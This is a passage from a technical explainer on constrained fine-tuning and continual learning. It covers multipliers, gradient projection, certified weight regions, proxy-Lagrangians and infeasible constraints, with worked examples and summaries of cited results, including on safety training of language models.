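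In one test by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, a network learned 20 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, ordinary training ended at 53% average accuracy and GEM at 86%. GEM's accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of 5 points after the network moved on to later ones. With five passes, ordinary training fell to 43% and GEM reached 89%, but GEM's accuracy on earlier tasks dropped by an average of 2 points. GEM limited the loss on stored examples, so this drop could come from stored examples that don't represent the earlier tasks well, as well as from the approximation in each step.

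Unlike multiplier methods, GEM learns nothing from its stored examples when the gradients agree. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) argues that this wastes the memory, since training directly on a small set of old examples causes less overfitting than Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had assumed. Gradient projection also tended to do worse than replay in the experiments by Elenter and colleagues.

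The condition also does not depend on how much tolerance remains. In the one-weight example, the old task's gradient at θ = 0 is zero, so GEM allows any first step. With a step size of 0.1, the model moves to θ = 0.2, where the two gradients point in opposite directions, the correction removes the whole step, and training stops. With a step size of 0.3, the model would stop at θ = 0.6, where the old loss is 0.36. The step size therefore determines how much the old loss rises, regardless of the developer's intended tolerance, and GEM does not move the model back if it exceeds that tolerance. A barrier-style gradient filter addresses this by making the condition depend on the remaining tolerance.

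### Projection in safety training

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply projection to language models, training for safety while protecting general capabilities such as truthfulness and following instructions. They compute one gradient for each protected capability from a small set of examples, then remove from every safety gradient the part that lies along any of these directions. This is stricter than GEM because it also removes movement that would help the protected capabilities. They prove that, to first order, the resulting update lowers the safety loss as fast as possible without changing the protected losses.

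Qwen2.5-7B was trained on safe answers and then, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows percentage scores on four of the ten tests.

| | Original model | Safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (resisting harmful requests) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
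| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

Projection prevented nearly all the loss in instruction-following and factual recall, but MMLU fell further with it than without it. On Llama3.1-8B, instruction-following still dropped from 67.3% to 57.7% with projection, and to 43.3% without it. Safety improved less with projection on two of the four safety tests. So projection greatly reduced some of the damage but did not enforce a limit on it. Supervised training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, 1 hour 49 minutes without it, and over four hours with general data mixed in.

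Sun and colleagues also varied how often they recomputed the protected directions during DPO. Plain DPO cut the SimpleQA score from 3.33% to 1.57%. Recomputing the directions every two steps gave 3.49%, every five steps 3.35% and every ten steps 2.91%. Computing them only once gave 1.50%, no better than plain DPO. Instruction-following and MMLU did not show the same pattern, and all these SimpleQA scores are very low, but the result suggests that protection based on the starting gradients can stop working during a run.

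### Why small safe steps can add up to damage

The first-order condition leaves out curvature. For a change Δθ in the weights, an old task's loss changes by

g_k · Δθ + ½ · Δθᵀ H_k Δθ + smaller terms,

where the matrix H_k records how the loss curves. Projection makes the first term zero and does nothing about the second. For a single step the second term is tiny, since it shrinks with the square of the step, but over a long run the total change in the weights is not small. A model that is already very good at the old task is the worst case, because its gradient there is close to zero and gives almost no information about which directions are dangerous.

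*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) shows how training can move a model in directions that harm the old task even when it starts out avoiding them. Suppose a model has a harmless weight a and a sensitive weight b, both starting at zero. The old task's loss is 50b² and the target loss is −a − ab. At the start the target gradient is (−1, 0), so training moves only a. The gradient's second component is −a, so as a grows, training also pushes b up. After a short training time t, a is about t, b is about t²/2 and the old loss is about 12.5t⁴. The old loss is 0.001 at t = 0.1, 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.33 at t = 0.4. Each doubling of the training time multiplies the damage by about 16, so a check early in the run would find almost no damage.

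Springer and colleagues prove that damage to safety grows at least this fast early in training when three conditions hold: safety depends on a few directions with high curvature, the target gradient starts out nearly at right angles to them, and the curvature of the target loss bends the training path towards them. Their claim that the damage is inevitable applies only under these conditions.

Their experiments test only part of the theorem. They fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets and measured how far each change in the weights overlapped with directions important for safe answers. With all weights trainable, most of the datasets that made the models more harmful also had higher overlap. One dataset did not fit this pattern, and there was no clear relationship under LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights and takes less computation. Measuring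 how the target loss bends the path would have taken too much computation, so these experiments do not directly support the third condition or the fourth-power growth.

Recomputing the gradients often, as GEM does at every step, reduces the problem because the old task's gradient reflects the danger once b has moved, but it does not undo that movement. Measuring the protected loss during training, as the multiplier update does, detects accumulated damage whatever its cause.

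### Certified regions

With both multipliers and projection, the developer still has to check the finished model. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) describes a method that does the checking before training. It searches for a region of weights around the current model in which every model keeps at least a chosen accuracy on the old task. Any later training that stays inside the region keeps at least that accuracy, whatever data or algorithm it uses.

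The regions are boxes, which give each weight a lowest and a highest allowed value. To certify a box, the method computes the worst result that any weights inside it could produce. Suppose a classifier has two weights, 0.5 and 0.2, and classifies an example with features 2 and 1 correctly whenever 2w₁ + w₂ is positive. That sum is currently 1.2. If each weight can move by up to 0.3, the lowest possible sum is 1.2 − 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so every model in the box classifies the example correctly. If each can move by up to 0.5, the lowest sum is −0.3, so the example is not certified. The share of old-task examples that are certified is a lower bound on the accuracy of every model in the box on those examples. For a network with several layers, the method passes the lowest and highest values from one layer to the next, which takes up to four times as much computation as running the network normally.

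A box that contains only the current model is always safe but leaves no room for fine-tuning, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest box that meets the accuracy floor. They again use primal-dual training, but here it adjusts the edges of the box. The search uses the average probability of the right answer as a surrogate for accuracy, while the final certificate uses true accuracy. Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual, except that any weight that leaves its range is moved back to the nearest edge. With several old tasks, the weights must stay in the overlap of all the boxes.

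The floor first holds for the examples used in the certificate. Extending it to new examples from the same source takes a margin of

√(log(1/β) / 2N)

for N independent held-out examples and a failure probability of β. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05 the margin is 3.9 points, so a certified 90% guarantees about 86%.

On a sequence of digit-recognition tasks, a small convolutional network trained this way was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. The constraint also made the network less flexible. In the hardest version of the digit test, where the network must tell apart all the digits it has seen so far, it reached only 20% accuracy on the second task with a plain box. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used some data from the second task to choose which weights to leave free. Without such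 data, the best result was 39%.

For language, they trained a single linear layer to detect hate speech from embeddings, the lists of numbers a large model produces to represent a text. They certified a box for the layer, then fine-tuned the layer on five other hate-speech datasets. They did the same for sentiment in several languages. The certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on the original task, but sometimes reduced accuracy on the new one.

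The certificates in these tests cover only a small classifier on top of fixed embeddings from large models. They would not apply if fine-tuning changed the large model itself or if the model generated text. Extending them is difficult because the bounds loosen with every layer. The calculation assumes the worst case for each intermediate value separately, including combinations that no single set of weights could produce. In a deep network, this restricts the early layers' weights to ranges so narrow that they are effectively frozen. The method suits a company that regularly updates a small classifier and must document its accuracy, but it cannot yet be used to fine-tune a chatbot.

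### What duality guarantees for neural networks

Full-scale fine-tuning has to rely on methods without such certificates, and of these, multipliers have the most developed theory. The theory starts with a lower bound that holds for any model. In a feasible model every s_i is zero or negative, so the added terms cannot raise the Lagrangian above the target loss. For any choice of multipliers, the minimum of the Lagrangian is therefore no higher than the best target loss a feasible model can reach. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that make this bound as high as possible, and the multiplier updates are an attempt to solve it. The duality gap, which is the difference between the highest bound and the true constrained optimum, is zero in the one-weight example.

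The three hypothetical training runs from earlier show a gap that is not zero. A gained 20 points and lost 8, B gained 11 and lost 1, and C, the right answer under a tolerance of 2, gained 12 and lost 2. With a multiplier λ, they score as follows:

- A: 20 − 6λ
- B: 11 + λ
- C: 12

As with fixed penalties, no value of λ selects C. When λ is below 9/7, A scores highest but exceeds the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above 9/7, B scores highest and is below the limit, so λ falls. Training would therefore alternate between A and B. At λ = 9/7, A and B both score 12.29, which exceeds the best feasible gain by 0.29, the duality gap.

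A rich enough family of models can close the gap. Suppose a model's output probabilities are one-seventh A's and six-sevenths B's. If the points measure cross-entropy, which is convex in a model's predictions though not in its weights, the mixture's loss on each example is at most the weighted average of A's and B's losses. The mixture therefore loses at most 8/7 + 6/7 = 2 points on the protected capability and gains at least 12.29 in the target domain, which beats C. The gap is small for a large network that can closely approximate any such mixture, but may be large for a small network that cannot.

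Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) show in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* that any class of models that can learn from examples without constraints can also learn with constraints. In both cases, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many examples. This result assumes that the constrained training problem can be solved, but with a neural network, even finding a model that meets the constraints may be hard. They therefore also analyse the dual problem, which needs only unconstrained training. With enough data, its solution approximately meets the constraints, and its target loss is within a fixed error of the best possible. That error depends on how rich the network is and how strict the constraints are, and more data does not reduce it.

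For reinforcement learning, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) similarly proves that the duality gap is zero when the policy can be any function. When the policy is a network with a finite number of weights, there is a gap, but it is at most proportional to the network's approximation error.

The guarantees also tend to require a strictly feasible model, one that meets every limit with some margin ξ. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) uses such a model to show that the best multipliers add up to at most B/ξ if the target loss always lies between 0 and B. In the one-weight example, θ = 0 meets the limit with a margin of ε and has a target loss of 1, so the best multiplier is at most 1/ε. For ε = 0.25, this bound is 4, while the best multiplier is 1. The bound grows to infinity as the margin shrinks to zero, and if no model can meet the limits,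 the multipliers can grow indefinitely.

Even good multipliers do not guarantee a good model. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) notes that the models produced during training may fail to solve the constrained problem, although the last or the best of them often does well in practice. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) explains that when the losses are not convex even in the predictions, as with error rates, several different models can tie for the minimum of the Lagrangian, and the multipliers then determine only an average of their protected losses. In the example, runs A and B tie at the correct multiplier of 9/7. Their weighted average loss is exactly the permitted 2 points, but B loses 1 point and A loses 8, four times the limit.

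Rahimi and colleagues define a number that measures how far the average can be from the losses of an actual optimal model. It is zero when the dual function is smooth at the best multipliers, as in the one-weight example, where every multiplier leads to a single model. In the example with three runs, the dual function instead has a kink at 9/7. When the number is not zero, more data does not remove it. They proved this for kernel methods, which are mathematically simpler than neural networks. The augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty on violations, can close the duality gap under extra conditions. In either case, multipliers that have stopped moving are not evidence that the final model meets its limits, so the developer has to measure the protected losses of the model that will be released.

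## Theory: enforcing a constraint on a score without a usable gradient

Multipliers and projection both rely on the gradient of the protected loss. But people usually want to protect a score such as accuracy or the refusal rate, which is a count of examples divided by a total. Cotter and colleagues call a limit on such a quantity a rate constraint. For a classifier that answers yes when its score f(x) is at least zero, the share of yes answers on n examples is

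(1/n) · Σ 1[f(x_j) ≥ 0],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Weighted sums of such shares, taken over different sets of examples, give accuracy, churn, the negative flip rate and recall (the share of true yes cases that the classifier finds). Like accuracy, the others have a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

If a developer puts such a rate straight into the Lagrangian, the multiplier rises for as long as the model breaks the limit, but it multiplies a gradient of zero, so the model trains as if the limit did not exist. Replacing the rate with a surrogate loss in both the model's updates and the multiplier's provides a usable gradient, but training then enforces a limit on the surrogate, which may be stricter or laxer than the limit on the rate.

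### Surrogates that are too strict or too lax

A common surrogate for the error rate is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is positive if the model picks the right answer and negative if it doesn't. Every wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never below the error rate, and capping it at 0.02 keeps the error rate at or below 2%. But a right answer with s = 0.5 still has a loss of 0.5. A model that gets every question right by that margin has an average hinge loss 25 times the cap, so the cap rules it out. Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019), in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*, warn that convex upper bounds can over-constrain a model or leave the problem with no solution.

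A limit based on cross-entropy can accept an update that lowers accuracy or reject a model that has lost none. In the earlier example with four two-choice questions, a limit on the rise in cross-entropy would accept the second update even with zero tolerance, although accuracy fell by 25 points. Dividing the new model's loss by log 2, so that every wrong answer counts for at least 1, and then subtracting the reference model's error rate gives a true upper bound on the accuracy lost. For the reference model itself, with a loss of 0.61 and an error rate of 25%, this bound is 0.61/0.69 − 0.25 = 0.63, or 63 points. A tolerance of 2 points would therefore exclude the reference model, even though its accuracy has not changed.

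Fairness research has a starker example of a surrogate that is too lax. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes a method that replaces the indicator 1[f(x) > 0] with the raw score f(x). Suppose a lender must accept two groups of ten applicants at equal rates. In the first group, one applicant scores 9 and the rest score −1. In the second, one scores −9 and the rest score 1. Both groups average zero, so the surrogate gap is zero, but the lender accepts 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that many existing surrogates have this weakness, and that a model can meet the surrogate limit and still be "surprisingly unfair".

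A closer surrogate would reduce both problems, though training would still target the surrogate rather than the score itself. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) uses non-convex curves, which can follow the jump from right to wrong more closely than convex ones.

### A proxy for the model, the real score for the multiplier

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, noticed that only the model's update in primal-dual training requires the gradient of the constraint. The multiplier's update requires just the constraint's value, which can be measured. A surrogate is therefore necessary only for the model's update, and they call a surrogate used for only one of the two updates a proxy.

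Write g_i(θ) for the measured excess over the i-th limit and g̃_i(θ) for its smooth proxy. The simplest version of the idea changes one term in ordinary primal-dual training:

- the model takes gradient steps on L_target(θ) + Σ λ_i · g̃_i(θ)
- the multipliers follow λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η_d · g_i(θ))

Suppose the tolerated accuracy loss is 0.02, the multiplier starts at zero and its step size is 10. The model is checked three times, and its accuracy loss is 0.05, then 0.03, then 0.01. The last two columns use hypothetical values to show what would happen on the same three models if the multiplier were updated from a loose surrogate instead.

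| Check | Accuracy lost | Measured excess | Multiplier | Surrogate excess | Multiplier using the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | +0.03 | 0.3 | +0.20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | +0.01 | 0.4 | +0.15 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.3 | +0.12 | 4.7 |

At the third check, the model satisfies the real limit, so the multiplier based on measured accuracy falls and training can shift back to the target domain, while the multiplier based on the proxy keeps rising. The proxy still determines the direction in which the model moves, so it must fall, at least roughly, when the score improves. Its scale matters much less, because the multiplier can double to compensate if the proxy is halved.

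The full proxy-Lagrangian also gives the target loss an adjustable weight, λ_0. The weights λ_0, λ_1, …, λ_m cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Training then has two objectives:

- choose θ to minimise λ_0 · L_target(θ) + Σ λ_i · g̃_i(θ)
- choose the weights to maximise Σ λ_i · g_i(θ)

The second sum has no term for λ_0. If the model breaks a limit, moving weight onto that limit increases the sum. If the model is strictly within every limit, every g_i is negative, so the sum is largest when all the weight is on λ_0. A high λ_0 therefore marks rounds when the model was feasible, which matters for the guarantee.

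### The equilibrium and its guarantee

In game theory terms, the two updates are players. With an ordinary Lagrangian, both players act on the same quantity and one gains whatever the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. With a proxy, it no longer is. If the model becomes more confident in answers that were already right, the hinge loss falls and the model player gains, but no answer changes, so the multiplier player loses nothing.

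In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. Finding one is computationally hard in general for games that are not zero-sum (the problem is PPAD-complete). Cotter and colleagues therefore look for something weaker, which they call a semi-coarse correlated equilibrium. It is a property of the whole training history, a list of T models with the weights in force at each round, and it has two conditions:

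- No single model, used in every round against the same weights, would have lowered the model player's average by more than ε_θ.
- No rule of the form "whenever there was weight on entry i, move it to entry j" would have raised the multiplier player's average by more than ε_λ. The gain from the best such rule is the swap regret.

The limit on the real score follows from the second condition. Take the rule that moves all of λ_0 onto limit i. That weight contributed nothing where it was, and after the move it would contribute λ_0 · g_i(θ) in each round. The average of these contributions can be at most ε_λ. Dividing by λ̄_0, the average of λ_0 over the run, gives

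weighted average of g_i ≤ ε_λ / λ̄_0,

where each model counts in proportion to the λ_0 of its round. If a developer picks one of the saved models at random with those probabilities, its expected excess over every measured limit is therefore small.

The guarantee for the target domain is weaker. The expected target loss is within (ε_θ + ε_λ)/λ̄_0 of the lowest loss any model can reach while meeting the proxy limits, rather than the real ones. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan acknowledge that this is no better than the guarantee for using proxy limits throughout. They argue that the real limits are usually less strict, so training can find a better model in practice.

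Both bounds are useless if λ̄_0 is close to zero. If some model meets every proxy limit with a margin γ, and the target loss varies over a range of at most B, then

λ̄_0 ≥ (γ − ε_θ − ε_λ) / (γ + B).

With γ = 0.1, B = 1 and both errors at 0.001, λ̄_0 is at least 0.089 and the expected excess is at most about 0.011. But neither figure is guaranteed when no model can meet the proxy limits, even if the real limits are easy to meet. This may happen with a proxy as loose as the cross-entropy bound above.

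The guarantee covers a random mixture because a single model may not be enough. In the earlier example with three runs, a blend of A and B beat C, the best single run within the tolerance. That argument relied on cross-entropy being convex. Using A for one query in seven and B for the rest gives the same result without that assumption, because the accuracy of a random mixture is the weighted average of its members' accuracies.

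A mixture of every saved model would be unwieldy, but a final step shrinks it. Measure the target loss and the excesses for each saved model, then choose probabilities p_1, …, p_T that solve

minimise Σ p_t · L_target(θ_t) subject to Σ p_t · g_i(θ_t) ≤ ε for every i.

This linear program always has a best solution that uses at most m + 1 models, where m is the number of limits. With one limit and the three runs above, the solution mixes A and B. The shrunken mixture is at least as good as the original on the data used for measurement.

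The proof assumes either that the target loss and proxies are convex in the weights, or that the model player can nearly minimise its objective in every round. Neither assumption holds for ordinary gradient training of a neural network, so the theory motivates the method in that setting but doesn't guarantee its result. Controlling swap regret also requires a more complicated multiplier update than the additive one in the worked example. In 2019 Narasimhan and colleagues proved that the additive update also works in the convex case, but more slowly. When they balance the errors in the target loss and the limits, both shrink like 1/T^(1/4) instead of 1/√T, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four times as many.

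### The 2018 experiments

Researchers tested these older methods on small classifiers. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan trained a linear model on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Among people who did, the rate of positive predictions for each of four groups had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. Without constraints, the test error was 14.2%, and the rate was 89.5% of the overall rate for women and 81.6% for Black people. Hinge surrogates on both sides raised these percentages to 106% and 111%, well above the requirement, but also raised the error to 15.5%. The proxy method kept the error at 14.2% and produced percentages of 94.4% and 94.9%, slightly violating the constraints on test data although the model had met them on its training data.

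The larger study by Cotter and colleagues covered seven datasets, with between 4,320 and 1.28 million training examples. The largest model had 93,600 parameters. Three of the tasks came from Google products and resemble the problem of protecting old abilities:

- Matching business listings: recall of at least 95% in each of 16 countries, along with a few similar limits.
- Filtering search results: in each of ten regions, lose at most 5% of the answers that the old classifier got right.
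- Recognising map queries: be at least as accurate as the old classifier in each of ten regions.

The table gives the test error, then the largest excess over any limit, in percentage points. The two constrained columns show results for shrunken mixtures, and the last column uses the full proxy-Lagrangian.

| Task | No constraints | Surrogate on both sides | Measured rate for the multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
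| Business listings | 15.2%, over by 23.6 | 25.4%, over by 2.8 | 19.8%, over by 9.0 |
| Search filtering | 27.6%, over by 32.3 | 33.7%, limits met | 32.4%, over by 1.3 |
| Map queries | 31.0%, over by 3.2 | 31.2%, over by 3.1 | 30.0%, over by 1.8 |

Unconstrained training on the filtering task cut the old classifier's error from 39.7% to 27.6%, but in one region the new classifier got wrong 37% of the answers the old classifier had got right. Both constrained methods prevented nearly all of that damage and kept about half or more of the improvement.

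On the map task, using surrogates on both sides barely changed the result. The surrogate limits may have been impossible to meet, since a classifier that is wrong on about 30% of examples has an average hinge loss of at least 0.3 and probably much more. Using measured rates reduced both the error and the violation.

On the other two tasks, the test data show a trade-off between accuracy and meeting the limits. The measured-rate mixtures met the limits on their training data, within rounding, but exceeded them on new examples. Surrogates that were too strict left an accidental safety margin, which offset part of this gap between training and test results but greatly reduced accuracy. The gap was widest for business listings, where some countries had very little data. On the census data, the full proxy-Lagrangian mixture in this study exceeded a limit by 5.6 points on test data, no better than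 unconstrained training. The limit for Black people in that data was enforced using only 345 positive training examples. Cotter and colleagues advise developers to expect such overfitting and to set limits tighter than they need.

They found the evidence inconclusive on whether the proxy-Lagrangian gives better models in practice, though it usually solved the training problem better. They also found little reason to prefer the complicated swap-regret update, except on the map task. A random mixture was not clearly necessary either, since the single best saved model often worked about as well. To choose that model, they ranked all the saved models by target loss and by worst violation, then took the one whose poorer rank was best. Keeping the last model was riskier. It was strictly worse than the best saved model on four of the seven test sets, and on data about reoffending the error and violations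 oscillated throughout training. As a simpler approach, they recommend using a smooth loss to train the model, using measured rates and the ordinary additive update for the multipliers, and choosing the best saved model at the end.

### Scores that are not simple sums

Some metrics, such as the ratio of positive to negative flips and the F-measure, combine rates in ways that no weighted sum can express. The F-measure is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the shares of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A surrogate for a rate can be negative, and a metric that takes its square root or logarithm is then undefined.

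Narasimhan and colleagues solve this by adding a third player. It chooses stand-in values ξ_k for the rates R_k(θ), and the constraint φ(R_1, …, R_K) ≤ 0 splits into

φ(ξ_1, …, ξ_K) ≤ 0 and R_k(θ) ≤ ξ_k for every k.

The awkward function φ now applies only to the stand-ins, and the model player deals only with simple rates, for which it can use proxies. The convergence proof needs φ to be convex. For sums of ratios, such as a difference in precision between two groups, the paper offers methods without a guarantee.

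They tested the convex case with linear models on six datasets, minimising a KL-based measure of unfairness while keeping the error rate at most 10% above that of an unconstrained model. Compared with a method that used surrogates for both players, theirs was fairer on three datasets, less fair on two and equally fair on one. On one of the two where it was less fair, the surrogate method exceeded the error limit by more. The best single model did about as well as the mixture on four datasets, but exceeded the error limit by more on the other two.

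### Turning a mixture into one model

A developer who wants one predictable model can average the mixture's members or let them vote, as Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan suggest, but the guarantee does not cover the resulting model. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) instead fixes the multipliers at their average over the run and trains once more, at the risk of lower accuracy or a mild violation of the constraint. The violation can also be large. In the example with three runs, A and B tie at the correct multiplier, so the final training could produce A as easily as B, and A is far over the limit.

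There is also a limit to how closely a fixed classifier can imitate a random one, as *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) discusses. If half of all inputs are identical, a fixed classifier must give them the same answer, while a random one can split them in any proportion. When inputs differ, a fixed classifier can split them by arbitrary details, but *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) notes that one such method typically gives similar people very different predictions.

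### What carries over to language models

The idea does not depend on the size or type of model. The multiplier can be updated using any numerical score, such as benchmark accuracy, the share of programs that pass their tests, a judge's refusal count or a negative flip rate. The proxy can be cross-entropy on correct answers or KL divergence from the reference model. (When a model samples its answers, policy-gradient methods can also estimate a gradient for expected accuracy directly.) The multiplier adjusts until measured accuracy is near its limit, so a developer doesn't have to guess which KL limit corresponds to a 2-point loss of accuracy.

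The compute needed to measure the score is a larger obstacle. The census model took 5,000 training steps, and a small classifier can score a fresh batch at every step. A language model may have to write hundreds of tokens for each of several hundred questions, so a developer might be able to run only 25 checks during training. The leading error term in the better bound shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. That factor is about 0.014 for 5,000 rounds and 0.2 for 25.

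The multiplier's step size also matters more when there are few updates. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier under a limit on its average predicted probability, trying 20 step sizes spanning six orders of magnitude. Fifteen reached the target. The five smallest failed because the multiplier grew too slowly for the length of the run, and rarer updates would presumably cause more failures. Larger steps would help, but they also amplify noise. With 200 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 points. At the step size of 10 in the worked example, an error of that size moves the multiplier by 0.28, almost as much as a real 3-point excess would.

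Ramirez and colleagues note that noisy estimates make multipliers fluctuate instead of settling. PI control damps this oscillation by setting the multiplier from both the current and the accumulated excess, but it adds settings to tune. Reusing the same 200 questions at every check would make the estimates steadier, but it would also let training overfit to those questions, as the business-listings model did to its small national datasets.

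Serving a random mixture is harder to justify for a chatbot than for a search filter. Two large models may need twice the memory of one, though they need much less extra if they differ only in LoRA matrices. Users would also get inconsistent behaviour, and a limit on the average gives weak protection when someone can try again. Suppose the protected capability is refusing harmful requests, and each new conversation uses model A with probability one in seven. Someone who starts ten conversations has a 79% chance of reaching A at least once.

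A developer would therefore probably release the best saved model and give up the guarantee, whose conditions large networks do not fully meet anyway. The multipliers would then be used only to produce good candidates near the limit.

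## Theory: when the constraints cannot all be met

If every limit is relative to the starting model and every tolerance is positive, the starting model is strictly feasible, meaning that it meets every limit with room to spare. The constrained problem therefore has a solution, though it may improve the target domain very little. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) rely on this fact when they train language models to forget chosen data while keeping other abilities. They cap the loss on the retained data at (1 + α) times its starting value, and note that strict feasibility is then "guaranteed by construction" for any α above zero.

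Some gain in the target domain is nearly always possible too. A small enough step against the target gradient stays within every tolerance, and it lowers the target loss unless that gradient is zero. But the gain may be too small to change any of the model's answers. The margin also shrinks with the starting loss. With α = 0.1, it is 0.05 for a starting loss of 0.5 but only 0.0001 for a starting loss of 0.001. Multipliers can become very large when margins are this thin.

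### How the guarantee fails

Several common situations fall outside this guarantee:

- The developer requires a minimum gain in the target domain, which the starting model does not have. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, write fine-tuning this way round: the model must give correct answers on the new task a probability above c, and training keeps the KL divergence from the reference model as low as it can.
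- An absolute floor lies above the starting score.
- The reference model is older than the starting model. Suppose the first release scored 80% on coding and the second 77%. A third release that starts from the second, with a tolerance of 2 points against the first, begins one point outside its limit.
- A tolerance is zero, so the starting model meets that limit with no margin.
- Absolute limits apply to single examples, and some examples have wrong or contradictory labels.
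- The model is too small to combine the required gain with the protected capabilities.

Absolute limits can conflict even when each is achievable alone. In *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024) cap a forecasting model's error separately at each future time step, and note that there may be no weights that satisfy all the caps. They base the caps on the errors of a model trained without constraints, which at least keeps them close to what a real model has achieved.

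With zero tolerance, strict feasibility is still possible if some other model beats the starting model on every protected capability. If the starting model is already as good as possible at one of them, strict feasibility is impossible because no model can satisfy that constraint with any margin.

Contradictory labels can make limits on individual examples impossible to meet, whatever the model's size. Suppose the same prompt appears twice with different "correct" answers. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one answer has a probability of 0.5 or lower and a loss of at least 0.69. No model can then keep the loss on every example below 0.69, although a cap on the average loss might be easy to meet. Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Learning*, encountered this problem in a set of face photographs labelled with ages, where some photographs appear more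 than once with different ages. In safety training, Hounie and colleagues require a high probability of refusal on every unsafe prompt and a low one on every safe prompt, so no model could meet both requirements for a prompt that was on both lists. Limits set relative to the starting model's loss on each example avoid the contradiction, because the starting model meets them even when labels conflict.

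Low capacity alone cannot make limits relative to the starting model infeasible, because the starting model already meets them. It only restricts how much the model can gain within those limits. No known simple count of spare capacity predicts whether a model has enough for a given gain. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (Okanohara, 2026) withdraws a threshold, proposed in earlier versions, that compared a measure of remaining capacity with the needs of the new task. In the paper's counterexample, the old task depends on one weight and the new task on two others. The threshold predicts a conflict, but training on the new task never changes the old task's loss.

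### Two tasks in conflict

The earlier one-weight example becomes infeasible if the developer also requires a minimum level of performance on the target. Let the old task's loss be θ² and the target loss (θ − 1)², and require

θ² ≤ a and (θ − 1)² ≤ b.

The old-task limit allows θ to be at most √a, and the target requirement needs θ to be at least 1 − √b. Both can hold only if

√a + √b ≥ 1.

With a = b = 0.16, no θ meets both limits, because θ would have to be at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. Adding the two losses shows the same thing, and this argument also works with many weights. The sum is lowest at θ = 0.5, where it is 0.5, but the two limits together allow only 0.32.

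Primal-dual training has no way to stop here. Give the old task the multiplier λ and the target the multiplier μ, and suppose that training has no other objective. The Lagrangian is

λ(θ² − 0.16) + μ((θ − 1)² − 0.16),

and its minimum is at θ = μ/(λ + μ). If the multipliers are equal, θ is 0.5 and each loss exceeds its limit by 0.09. Both multipliers therefore rise by the same amount, θ stays where it is, and the next round is no different. With a multiplier step size of 2, multipliers that start at 1 reach 2.8 after 10 rounds, 19 after 100 and 181 after 1,000. If they start unequal, the task with the larger excess gains weight faster, which brings θ back towards 0.5.

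Growing multipliers also enlarge the gradients, so a learning rate that worked at the start can become far too large. In the age-prediction task, Ramirez and colleagues rescaled the ages to have a variance of 1 and required zero error on every training photograph. The average squared error on the training data was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for ordinary training, and the largest error on any one photograph was 0.87, compared with 0.37. They attribute the poor result to multipliers that grew indefinitely and destabilised training.

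Conflict between tasks is probably normal. Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu (2026) argue in *PMF-CL* that tasks rarely share a single best model, so zero forgetting is impossible in general. But they measure forgetting from the lowest loss any model could reach on a task, so even the starting model may count as having forgotten something. If the limit is instead set relative to the starting model's performance, that model always meets it.

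### What growing multipliers can and cannot prove

A multiplier can grow forever even though a feasible model exists. In the one-weight example with a single limit, θ² ≤ 0, the starting model θ = 0 meets the limit. But training minimises the Lagrangian at θ = 1/(1 + λ), which reaches zero only if λ is infinite, so the multiplier keeps growing. The growth does slow. With a step size of 2, the multiplier is about 17 after 1,000 rounds, and the old task's loss has fallen to 0.003.

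Multipliers can also stay bounded when no single model meets all the constraints. Suppose training can produce only two of the earlier hypothetical runs, A and B. A gains 20 points and loses 8, while B gains 11 and loses 1. The developer requires a gain of at least 12 and a loss of at most 2. Neither run meets both requirements, but using A for one query in eight and B for the rest gives an average gain of 12.1 and an average loss of 1.9. The multipliers respond to these averages, so they fluctuate within a fixed range while training switches between A and B.

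### Feasible endpoints and feasible paths

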